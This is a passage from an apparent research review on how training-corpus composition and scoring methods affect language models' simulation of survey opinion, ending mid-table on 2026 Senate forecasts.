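Much of the web does not record anyone's personal opinion. Of the 10.3 million websites that Lucy and colleagues studied, 7.7 million belonged to organisations. A plumbing company's site, for example, adds to the English share of the crawl but doesn't add a personal opinion that a poll would count. Among the individual owners, the largest occupational group worked in the arts, design, entertainment, sport and media. The study covers only sites with a page about their owner, so we can learn little from it about people who post on forums.

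Knowing who wrote the books in a corpus is not enough to determine the mix of opinions in them, because novelists also write lines for characters with whom they disagree. BookCorpus, which Google used to train its 2018 model BERT, contains 7,185 self-published novels. Books3, a later collection, appears to come from a file-sharing download of hundreds of thousands of copyrighted e-books. In a preliminary analysis, Gururangan and colleagues found that the most common authors in Books3, including Danielle Steel and L. Ron Hubbard, were American and British, especially writers of romance, mysteries and children's books.

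Books and old web pages also contain opinions that their writers' societies may since have abandoned. Suppose support for a policy rose steadily from 30% to 60% over twenty years and a corpus held equal amounts of representative text from each year. Average support in the text would be 45%, 15 points below current support. A model can avoid this error if it learns to tell when a text was written. Web corpora cover a shorter period than libraries do. Dodge and colleagues estimated from the Internet Archive's records that 92% of C4's pages dated from 2011 to 2019.

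### Blocked crawlers and state media

Common Crawl cannot copy the whole web. It gives priority to sites close to the centre of the network of links, so it is less likely to include a page that few others link to. It also limits its requests to any one server, which leaves the largest sites underrepresented. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, compared a sample of one crawl with the million most visited websites. The languages and topics were similar, except that the crawl had more German and less adult content.

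Website owners can keep crawlers out through robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages. Compliance is voluntary, but research from 2025 found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected it. In September 2025, 10.6% of the top million sites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's. About a quarter of the thousand most popular sites blocked OpenAI's.

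Politically neutral and more reliable news sites were much more likely to block OpenAI's crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check and found that 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked it, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. It was also blocked by 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting, but only 3.7% of those rated low. These ratings are one organisation's judgement. The gap was smaller when sites were classified by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter, but sites with balanced audiences still blocked the crawler more often (18.5%) than sites with strongly partisan audiences on either side (about 7%).

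Consistent with these figures, the share of FineWeb's tokens from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the rise. They also report much larger increases for the periods before and after 2023 (54.6% for left-wing sites and 43.5% for right-wing ones), so the direction of the change is more certain than its size.

Old crawls still contain the articles an outlet published before it began blocking crawlers. More than 20% of the pre-2024 tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for its educational value, came from sites that now block Common Crawl. A corpus can therefore contain a newspaper's coverage of past elections but little of its recent coverage. The missing articles include reports of recent polls, so a model's estimates of public opinion could be out of date. Some developers pay publishers for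 access. The Wall Street Journal and Le Monde, for example, allow OpenAI's crawlers and block others, so two companies crawling the same web can collect different news.

By withdrawing from the crawl, publishers have also changed which governments' media it contains. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence, and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. They used ratings from the State Media Monitor project to separate outlets under government editorial control from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In the English crawls, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, but the 2022 ratings give a similar rise, from 33% to 82%.

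Government-controlled outlets remained a small part of the English corpus. State media, controlled and independent together, fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19% over the same period. Multiplying the shares shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. Controlled outlets published much more from 2016, but the jump in their share of state media since late 2024 came mainly from independent broadcasters blocking crawlers.

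State media supply a far larger share of the text in languages that have little other text. In FineWeb-2, they account for 17.8% of Uyghur pages, 8.3% of Turkmen and 7.8% of Belarusian, compared with 1.0% of Russian and 0.2% of Chinese. More than half of the Uyghur and Belarusian state media pages come from controlled outlets, which therefore supply about a tenth of all Uyghur pages. Heavy reliance on state media can be fairly benign. Public broadcasters supply 7.7% of the text in Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, and 6.4% of the text in Scottish Gaelic, and none of it comes from controlled outlets.

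On a disputed subject, the side that publishes more can dominate the coverage in a corpus even when state media make up a tiny part of it. Li and colleagues counted 215,984 English-language articles from state-controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian outlets write that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while the Ukrainian outlets write that Russia annexed it. These counts don't measure how many Russians or Ukrainians hold either view. The comparison also leaves out private media and ordinary users, who write about Crimea too.

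### What the filters keep

Raw crawls are full of menus, advertisements, computer code and copies of the same page, and developers remove most of this before training. Google's rules for C4 reduced the April 2019 crawl from 1.4 trillion tokens of English to 198 billion by dropping pages with fewer than five sentences, lines without closing punctuation and much else. Rules like these also remove short, informal comments, in which people often give their opinions.

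The last step in filtering C4 deleted every page that contained any word from a blocklist of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. This removed only 8% of the remaining documents but 21% of the tokens, because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. Deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those kept. Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text in African American English and text discussing gay, lesbian and transgender people. Because a blocklist matches words regardless of context, it can delete discussions of sexuality along with pornography, and so remove the opinions of the people most affected by a policy.

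A quality classifier scores each document as a whole. The developer trains a simple statistical model to tell examples of writing considered good from a random sample of web pages by their words. The model scores each new page by the probability that it belongs with the good examples, and pages with higher scores are more likely to enter the corpus. OpenAI's good examples for GPT-3, in 2020, included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended.

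Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They used school newspapers because web pages rarely identify their authors, while a school's postcode can be matched to census data. Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The scores did not correspond to the factual reliability of news sources or to literary prizes, so the classifier was not simply detecting good writing.

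In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, the filter scored articles about Trump and the presidential election 35 percentage points higher than articles about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. The filter thus favoured political writing but gave lower scores to writing in the first person, in which people usually say what they think. The school newspapers all used the same website template and are not a random sample. The census data describe the area around each school, but the students who write for its newspaper may be better off than their neighbours.

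Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on their 10.3 million websites and found that topic often mattered more than place. One set of rules, from Google DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher, removed 47% of pages from women's fashion sites and 19% from legal sites, and 42% of pages by jewellery designers and 16% by counsellors. Removal rates varied much less between world regions, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Many of the fashion pages were lists of products, so deleting them probably removed few opinions from the corpus. Filters meant to keep only English deleted some English pages from countries where English is not the main language, partly because they treat each page as being in a single language.

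Newer filters often use a language model to judge text. To build FineWeb-Edu in 2024, Hugging Face had a language model rate about half a million passages for educational value, from 0 to 5, and trained a smaller model to predict the ratings for the rest of FineWeb. The filter keeps passages that score at least 3. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 9.7% of FineWeb's text since 2022 would pass, which makes this filter far stricter than C4's blocklist.

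FineWeb-Edu's filter learned from different examples than GPT-3's classifier, so it may not prefer the same writers. It probably does share the preference for formal, explanatory prose, since a textbook chapter on the minimum wage should score higher than an argument about it between neighbours. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured how much text passes the filter, but not who wrote it. Hugging Face promoted the filter based on knowledge and reasoning tests, but a corpus can lose many people's opinions without lowering a model's score on such tests.

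### How much each source counts

A source's influence depends on its size and on whether a developer trains on it several times, once or only in part. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) lists BookCorpus at about 1.3 billion tokens, Wikipedia at 4.3 billion, C4 at 156 billion and RefinedWeb, another filtered version of Common Crawl, at 600 billion. If a developer combined Wikipedia with C4 and used each once, Wikipedia would supply 2.7% of the training text. Using Wikipedia five times would raise that to about 12% and give its small group of regular editors more than four times the influence.

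Repetition can also happen unintentionally. Hugging Face removed duplicates within each of FineWeb's crawls but not between them. Removing duplicates would reduce Li and colleagues' 118 million state media articles to 58 million. An article that stays online for years can enter the corpus again with each crawl, while a post that its author deletes after a week may never enter it. In the version of Meng's identity that allows for unequal amounts of text, these repetitions give more weight to whoever wrote the pages that stayed online.

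### From skewed text to wrong predictions

An audit can show that a group wrote little of a corpus, but the effect on predictions depends on what the missing people think and on how the model uses the text it has. There is good evidence that a language's share of a corpus affects some abilities. Burkert and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between models' translation quality and the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. But a model that translates Tamil badly may still predict Tamil speakers' opinions accurately if its training text included an English-language report of a poll of them.

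Unlike most auditors, Dodge and colleagues also compared a bias in C4 with a model's answers. They gave a question-answering model 294,000 questions that each described two people of different ethnicities and asked, for example, which was the bad driver. The model tended to favour Jewish people and disfavour Arabs. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally charged words near "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was smaller in C4's New York Times articles and absent in its Al Jazeera articles, so the choice of sources can change such associations. This pattern is consistent with the corpus causing the model's bias, but a comparison of two groups in one model cannot establish that it did.

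A model can also be much less accurate about one group than another when both have the same share of the corpus. Suppose two small countries each supply 0.1% of the text, but the writers in the first hold much the same views as the rest of the population, while most of the writers in the second work for the government. An audit of languages or countries would give both the same figure. A model that learned faithfully from the text could describe opinion in the first country well, but for the second it would present official opinion as public opinion.

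## How a model's answers are scored against a survey

Researchers measure how far a model's predictions are from what people think by comparing its answers with survey responses. They convert the model's output into a distribution of opinions and then measure its distance from the human distribution. The conversion method and the distance measure can each affect the result as much as the choice of model does.

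### Three ways to get an opinion distribution

One method uses the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) set out questions from the US pollster Pew Research as multiple choice, with a letter for each option, and recorded the probability the model gave to each letter as the next piece of text. It analysed refusals separately and rescaled the probabilities of the remaining options to add up to 100%. If a model gives 30% to A, 10% to B and 60% to everything else, its opinion distribution is 75% A and 25% B. The method needs only one query per question, but many providers reveal only the few highest probabilities.

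Researchers can also count many sampled answers, either by putting the question to the model repeatedly, with or without persona prompts, or by asking it to write thirty answers in a row. Counting adds chance error, as in a small poll. Meister and colleagues calculated that even thirty draws from the true human distribution would leave about 11.5% of the answers on the wrong option.

Researchers can also ask the model what percentage of people choose each option. In tests by Meister and colleagues, GPT-4's stated percentages were far more accurate than its answer probabilities, and its thirty written answers fell in between, with an error of 0.278. Overconfidence explains much of the gap between the stated percentages and the probabilities. GPT-4 put most of its probability on one or two options, and spreading the probabilities out by a fixed formula halved their error, to 0.273. The same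 correction lowered the error of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, only from 0.495 to 0.469.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight variants of these methods, using 32 million answers generated by ten open models to four US and German political surveys. Stated percentages were among the most accurate methods for groups in all four surveys. On the 2025 German election, which was probably too recent to be in the training text, the misplaced share of the vote was about 30 percentage points lower with stated percentages than with raw answer probabilities. Letting a model reason in writing before it answered did not consistently improve accuracy.

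For the strongest current models, the choice between sampling and stated percentages matters less. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* counts a model as worth 20 respondents if its error equals that of a random sample of 20 people. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 23.2 respondents when it stated percentages and 22.0 when it answered as sixteen personas. For GPT-6.1-sol, the figures were 20.3 and 16.0. Raw answer probabilities remain unreliable, at least in small models. In three recent open models, they were worth between 1.3 and 3.9 respondents, while giving every option an equal share was worth 4.4.

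Studies also often omit whether the model picked the most probable continuation every time or drew continuations at random according to their probabilities. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tried both methods on 143 World Values Survey questions with four small open models. When one of them, Mistral 7B, explained each answer before giving it, random draws gave a mean squared difference of 0.022 from average American answers, about the gap between two Western countries. Always picking the most probable continuation gave 0.188, compared with 0.069 between Germany and Iran, the most distant pair of countries in the study.

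### The opinion alignment score

Santurkar and colleagues compared distributions with an opinion alignment score, which they averaged over questions:

opinion alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of answer options, excluding refusal. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Moving all the answers by one option counts as a distance of 1.

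Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all". People answer 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a model answers 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. To make the model match the people, 30% of its answers must move from the second option to the first, 40% from the third to the second and 30% from the fourth to the third. The distance is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3, or 1.0. The score is 1 minus a third of the distance, or 0.67, even though the model's percentages are the reverse of the people's.

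The score takes the order of the options into account. If everyone answered "a great deal", a model that always chose the next option down would score 0.67 and one that always chose "not at all" would score 0. A measure that counts only misplaced answers, like the one Meister and colleagues use, would rate both models as completely wrong.

A model that gave each of the four options 25% would be 0.5 away from the people in the example and would score 0.83, despite using no information about them. An even split can never score below 0.5, because the worst case is a public that unanimously chooses an option at one end of the scale, which puts the model's answers half the scale away on average. A score of 0.8 therefore means little until we know what an even split would score on the same questions.

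### Answer order and the drift towards even answers

A model that always splits its answers evenly among the options will also seem to represent some groups better than others. It scores 0.83 for the people in the example, but 0.95 for a group whose answers split 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%.

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) read the answer probabilities of 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, for 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every year. The models' answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and many models, especially small ones, favoured whichever answer was labelled A. As an illustration, the researchers show a model answering whether a person gave birth in the past year. It puts 82% on A and 11% on B when A means yes, and 80% on A and 15% on B when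 A means no. Rescaling each pair to total 100% and averaging over the two orders gives 52% yes, although most survey respondents answered no.

Averaging over the possible orders of the answer choices removes a model's preference for a letter. Base models' averaged answers were close to an even split on every question, regardless of the model's size. Post-trained models' answers varied more from question to question, but were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but was nearer to it than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

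The researchers then repeated the analysis on opinion surveys. Again, each model seemed to best represent the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. In the Pew polls, these included people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, the same groups that Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models matched best. Llama 2 Chat 70B and two Llama 3 Instruct models fit this pattern only after the averaging. A high score for a group is therefore poor evidence that the group wrote much of the corpus.

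Current models that state percentages do not show this drift towards even answers. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, all sixteen models scored better than even answers would, although the three smallest did so only after their probabilities were statistically rescaled. *SimBench* also found that accuracy rises steadily with model size across 45 models. But evenly divided populations can still look well represented, as Mongolia did when Liu and colleagues had OLMo-3.1 state percentages. Anyone who ranks groups by score should also report what even answers would score for each group.

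Answer order still affects some models, too. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) found that reversing the answer scale moved the average answers of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asked recent models for verdicts instead of survey answers and found mostly small effects. The exception was GPT-5-mini, which shifted by up to 23 percentage points towards the last option in yes-or-no answers and 16 points towards the first in open-ended ones.

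According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, researchers disagree about which answer positions models favour. Telling a model that the order is random does not remove the bias, so the researcher has to vary the order and average the results. For a scale such as "a great deal" to "not at all", this usually means reversing it half the time, because shuffling would break up the scale. Publishing the results for each order also helps, because an average of 50% for one of two answers can come from a model that gives it 50% in both orders or from one that gives 90% to whichever answer comes first.

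### Matching the totals without matching the people

Suppose half of a population supports both a tax rise and more spending on schools, and the other half opposes both. A silicon sample whose members answer each question by tossing a coin would match both totals, but about half of its members would support one policy and oppose the other, which no one in the population does. This error matters to a pollster who wants to know what supporters of the tax rise think about school spending, though not to one who needs only the totals.

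Libovický tested for such errors by calculating the correlation between answers to every pair of questions, across real respondents and across repeated runs of a model. The distance between two countries' tables of correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral's table was 1.62 away from that of the United States in the set-up that best matched American answers to individual questions. Its answers were also more strongly correlated with one another than people's were, which in a person would suggest a more rigid set of beliefs.

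In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 language models the profiles of Lithuanian employees and 68 questions about their work. They combined six tests, including how well each model preserved correlations and group differences, into one score. The best model scored 0.81, and the same employees' real answers scored 0.89. A Gaussian copula, a fairly simple statistical model that reproduces each question's totals and the correlations between pairs of questions, did as well as the best language model, scoring 0.82, but it had to be fitted to other employees' real answers first.

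Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compare whole respondents. They treat each person's answers to 100 questions as a point and measure the distance from each real person to the most similar simulated one. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, so that the result reflects the people whom the simulation covers worst without depending on a single outlier. Dividing by the same figure for real people and their nearest real neighbours gives the respondent coverage gap:

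respondent coverage gap = distance from real to simulated people / distance from real to other real people

A gap of 1 means the silicon sample covers the population as well as another human sample would. Kumagae and Kaneko used answers from 2,594 Americans in the World Values Survey and 5,453 in the 2024 American National Election Studies. They defined groups by up to eight attributes, such as sex and age, and had six models generate 100 respondents for each group. The prompts included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers.

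| Source of the simulated respondents | World Values Survey | Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Mixture of two types of respondent | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Independent draws from each question's totals | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six language models | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |
| The same models with corrected totals | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |

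All six models did worse than independent draws, which ignore any connection between a person's answers. The comparison favors the statistical baselines, because they used the real answers of the groups on which they were tested. When the models' totals are corrected, they have the same information as the independent draws and do slightly better than them. This suggests that the models have learned something about which opinions go together, but less than a table of correlations contains.

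Some models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, produced too many typical people, while others, such as Qwen3.5-9B on the election survey, produced people unlike any real respondent. Results improved only slowly as samples grew. With 10,000 simulated people per group on part of the World Values Survey data, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while independent draws reached 1.003. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly beat independent draws on the election survey but did not beat the copula.

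Scores for individual questions cannot detect these failures, and some correlation scores also miss them. One such score compares how answers vary together across groups, so it does not change when answers are shuffled among the members of a group. On the World Values Survey, independent draws scored 0.994 on this measure, almost the same as the 0.995 that half of the real sample scored against the other half.

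A model can predict individuals well but reproduce the distribution of answers poorly. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, tested four language models on Europeans' attitudes to AI. Of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors for individuals, but other models sometimes matched the spread of answers better. Conventional statistical models trained on the real answers predicted individuals better than any of the language models, but their predictions varied far too little. This is expected, because the safest guess for each person is close to the average for similar people.

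### Published polls in the training text

A model can also score well on an old survey because its training text included the results. Recalling those results can hide how training text by unrepresentative writers affects the model's other predictions, so a test of that effect needs questions whose results were not in the training text.

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, but only 13 to 79 on each of the six other survey programmes. The higher figure is probably due to recall, because the General Social Survey is a long-running and widely cited US study.

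Asking a model whether it recalls a survey's results is a weak check on whether it saw the data in training. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) asked three models for the published results of the 2022 General Social Survey and told them to answer only if they recalled the figures. In every run, all three replied that they did not. But a figure may influence a model that cannot identify it as a memory, and the model may have seen the file of individual responses instead of the totals.

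Polls conducted after a model was trained are a better test. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* used 250 questions from polls that began between 1 October and 6 November 2026. The models ranked in almost the same order as on older surveys, so recall explains little of the difference between them. But new polls often repeat old questions. On a separate set of weekly US poll questions, the best model was worth 75 respondents on questions that appeared in more than one week and 28 on the rest. The model may have memorized earlier results, or opinion on the repeated questions may be easier to predict.

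### Baselines

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* expresses a model's accuracy as the size of the random sample that would have the same expected squared error. A sample of n people has an expected squared error of V/n, where V is the sum of θ(1 − θ) over all the options and θ is the share of the population that chooses each option. A model with a squared error of G is therefore worth V/G respondents. In the earlier example with answers of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, V is 0.70. A model that splits its answers evenly has a squared error of 0.05 and is worth 14 respondents, while the model that reversed the order of the options has an error of 0.20 and is worth 3.5. One question is too few to judge a model, so the paper averages V and G over many questions before dividing.

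| Source of the prediction | Worth on 961 older questions | Worth on 250 new poll questions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share for every option | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Average result of other questions with the same options | 8.1 | 13.4 |
| Another population's answer to the same question | 9.8 | 16.9 |
| Weakest of sixteen models | 6.2 | 6.8 |
| Strongest of sixteen models | 23.2 | 49.1 |

On the new polls, the second baseline was available for only 101 questions and the third for only 24. On the older surveys, another population's answer was more accurate than any of the five open models. A recent poll is a much harder baseline to beat. For 44 questions that the same pollster repeated within five weeks, the earlier result was as accurate as a poll of 286 respondents, while the models were as accurate as polls of between 18 and 86.

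Human guesses are also a useful comparison. When Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to estimate how various groups had answered, the workers' average error was 0.250, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. A realistic upper limit on accuracy is also necessary, because two good samples of the same population never agree perfectly. Ahnert and colleagues estimate this limit for groups by repeatedly drawing a third of the human respondents.

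For a subgroup, the obvious baseline is the result for the whole population. Across twenty American groups in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, this baseline was as accurate as a survey of 15 members of the group, while eleven GPT and Claude models were as accurate as surveys of between 6 and 27. For broad groups such as men and women, the baseline was as accurate as a survey of 179 members, compared with 34 for the best model.

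## Comparisons with surveys in the United States

Two studies from 2023 shaped much of the later research on simulated American opinion, and at first sight they contradict each other.

Argyle and colleagues, in *Out of One, Many*, wrote short descriptions of thousands of people who took part in the American National Election Studies (ANES) between 2012 and 2020, including each person's party and ideology. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, then used each description to predict how the person had voted. Its predictions matched the actual votes about 90% of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026).

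Santurkar and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on OpinionQA, a dataset they built from 15 Pew polls, which contains 1,498 questions and the answers of 60 demographic groups. By their opinion alignment score, the models' default opinions on most topics were about as far from those of the US public as Democrats' views on climate change are from Republicans'. All nine models were poor matches for people over 65, Mormons and widowed people.

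Santurkar and colleagues found that persona prompts helped only a little. They tried three kinds: a multiple-choice answer that gave the person's group, a short biographical statement, and an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. Most models moved closer to the group's real answers, but they still did poorly on the groups they had matched poorly before.

### How both results can be true

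If a model always gives the most common answer in a group, and 90% of the group vote for one candidate, the model is right about 90% of the members and overestimates the candidate's share by 10 points. If the group splits 55 to 45 on a question about privacy, the model is right about only 55% of the members and overestimates the majority's share by 45 points.

Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to predict how people voted, which their party nearly determines, and included each person's party in the prompt. OpinionQA covers many subjects on which party predicts answers less well, and its score compares whole distributions of answers. Santurkar and colleagues also described a group by a single trait, such as being widowed, which does not help much in predicting views on guns. News organisations publish detailed breakdowns of how Americans vote, so GPT-3's training data probably included the voting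 patterns of many of the groups it was asked about.

Differences between groups in OpinionQA were often small. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 for very conservative people, 0.792 for moderates and 0.768 for very liberal people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later showed that gaps between groups can arise simply because some groups' answers are more evenly spread. The low scores for Mormons and older people are therefore weak evidence that these people wrote little of the corpus.

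The groups that the models matched best also changed with the subject. Two OpenAI models that generally gave liberal answers gave conservative ones on religion. Meng's data defect correlation can differ for every question, so this could happen if people who write about religion are more religious than the public. It could also happen if post-training moved the models' answers on some subjects but not on others.

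### Averages that hide other errors

Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, tested a use closer to ordinary survey research. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, personas with demographic and political traits and asked how each persona would feel about social and political groups. The model's average ratings were fairly close to those in the ANES, but its ratings varied far less than the real ones.

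Survey researchers use such ratings to study relationships, for instance how much more warmly older people feel towards the police than younger people of the same party and income. Regression coefficients measure these differences. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026), a review of the field, reports that 48% of the coefficients from the simulated answers differed significantly from the human ones, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold. A researcher who checked only the averages would have had little reason to expect this.

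Bisbee and colleagues also found that the same prompt gave different results over three months. A developer can change a model's post-training without repeating its pretraining, so a shift like this is more likely to come from post-training than from the corpus.

### Pew's digital twins

In September 2026 Pew Research Center published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test that used much richer information about each person. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues built digital twins of members of Pew's survey panel. A digital twin is a language model that answers as one particular person. Pew gave the model each panelist's demographic profile and earlier answers, then had it complete new questionnaires as that panelist (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026, *Necessary for What?*).

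Hou and Wang report that the twins' percentages differed from the panel's by an average of about 12 points across nearly 300 questions from three recent questionnaires. If half of the panel supported a policy, a typical error would put support at 38% or 62%. Because Pew modelled the twins on real panelists, the simulated sample already had about the right mix of ages, races and parties. Nearly all of the error must therefore have come from how the twins answered, and reweighting them could have removed little of it.

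Chapekis and colleagues found that the twins were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In their chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they also report that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Santurkar and colleagues had found an extreme case of such near-unanimity in 2023, when one of OpenAI's post-trained models put approval of Joe Biden above 99%.

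Other studies report the opposite error, including the national test by Morris and colleagues, in which Democrats and Republicans looked too alike. How researchers collect the answers may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a model estimates that 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans support a policy. If every simulated person gives the likelier answer, support is 100% among Democrats and 0% among Republicans. If the researcher averages the probabilities, the gap stays at 15 points, which understates the real gap if the model's probabilities are too close to 50%. Morris and colleagues used probabilities. Pew's nearly universal answers look more like the result of collecting one answer from each simulated person.

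Wang and colleagues also used probabilities and found that models made groups look too similar. They used answers from 1,000 members of Pew's panel to 63 questions on economic inequality, and from 1,513 Americans in the International Social Survey Programme to 27 questions on subjects such as immigration and national pride. Eleven open models predicted the answers to both surveys, and three commercial models predicted the answers to Pew's. To predict a person's answer, each model received eight of their answers to other questions and, in the main comparison, 15 demographic facts about them.

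The models preserved differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts. They shrank or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality, and larger models made these errors too. The distortions were worst for religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

Wang and colleagues tested where the remaining group differences came from by combining each person's earlier answers with the demographic profile of a randomly chosen person. A Catholic's answers might appear with a Protestant's profile, for example. The predictions differed more between the groups named in the prompts than between people's actual groups, so the models were relying more on the demographic label than on the person's own answers.

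Simulated Catholics and Protestants in a silicon sample may differ in a familiar way only because the model associates certain answers with the words "Catholic" and "Protestant." A pollster checking the sample could mistake this for evidence that the model has captured what these people think.

### Predictions that are worse than the national average

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) covers a wider range of subjects. It compared three leading models, given persona prompts, with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The questions concerned health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values. The groups differed in sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

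The models' answers for these groups were less accurate than using the survey's average answer for every group. Suppose 47% of one group and 53% of another support a policy, and the overall figure is 50%. Using the overall figure for both groups gives an error of 3 points each. A model that estimates 40% and 60% correctly identifies the more supportive group but is off by 7 points for each.

This comparison is a demanding test for the models. The average comes from real respondents, so a pollster who had replaced the survey with a simulation would not have it. It is also a very good guess for groups that barely differ. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* found that, across twenty groups in the General Social Survey, the overall result was as accurate as a survey of 36 members of the group. For Democrats, Republicans and independents in new polls, it was only as accurate as a survey of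 11 members. Ratto's groups did not include political parties, for which a model would have had a better chance of beating the average.

The finding still matters to anyone who buys synthetic data to learn about groups. If a company already has a national survey, using one of these models to break the survey results down by income or education would, on average, make its estimates worse.

The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. They erased group differences in access to services and other everyday experiences on some questions, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on others. Because the direction of the error depended on the topic, the method of collecting answers cannot fully explain the conflicting results elsewhere. The models also rarely identified which groups differed most.

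Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that models preserved differences in circumstances. This may be because a person's income predicts their savings better than it predicts whether they can get help from a public service. The models in that study were also given eight of the person's real answers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

The survey firm Verasight has published six reports on synthetic surveys. It sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated ones are worse, but its results include some successes for the models.

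FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the main results of Verasight's first report. The simulated figures for Trump approval and voting for Congress were off by 4 to 23 points, depending on the model. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump, and it almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did.

The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and for Black respondents the error on disapproval of Trump reached 15. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* gives an average of 10 points for subgroups, with errors of up to 30 for the smallest. Some of the largest errors may be due to small samples in the human survey. If only 20 members of a group took part, their answers could easily differ from the group's true opinion by 10 points.

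Richer simulations did not reliably improve accuracy. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* switched to GPT-5, let it reason before answering, and gave it information on turnout and political attitudes, but one estimate of attitudes to immigration was still 11.3 points off. In the later test by Morris and colleagues, using newer models, combining models and adding live news did not help, and sometimes made the answers worse. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

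That test's national figures were accurate on much-polled questions such as Trump approval, but much less so on newer or less prominent ones. This fits the idea that models learn from published polls. On a new question, the model has to infer an answer from related text, so the mix of writers in the corpus matters more. But a new question may also concern events after the model was trained, which even a complete record of everyone's earlier opinions would not cover. Novelty is not the only source of difficulty, since immigration questions were also difficult and pollsters have asked them for decades.

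### The 2026 Senate elections

Forecasting an election tests a model on a result it cannot have seen. Five weeks before the November 2026 elections, Verasight forecast 14 competitive Senate races. For each state, it drew 1,000 simulated people from a detailed statistical description of the electorate, which it had adjusted to match the 2024 result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, estimated each person's probability of voting for either party's candidate.

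| | Synthetic forecast | Polling averages from the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
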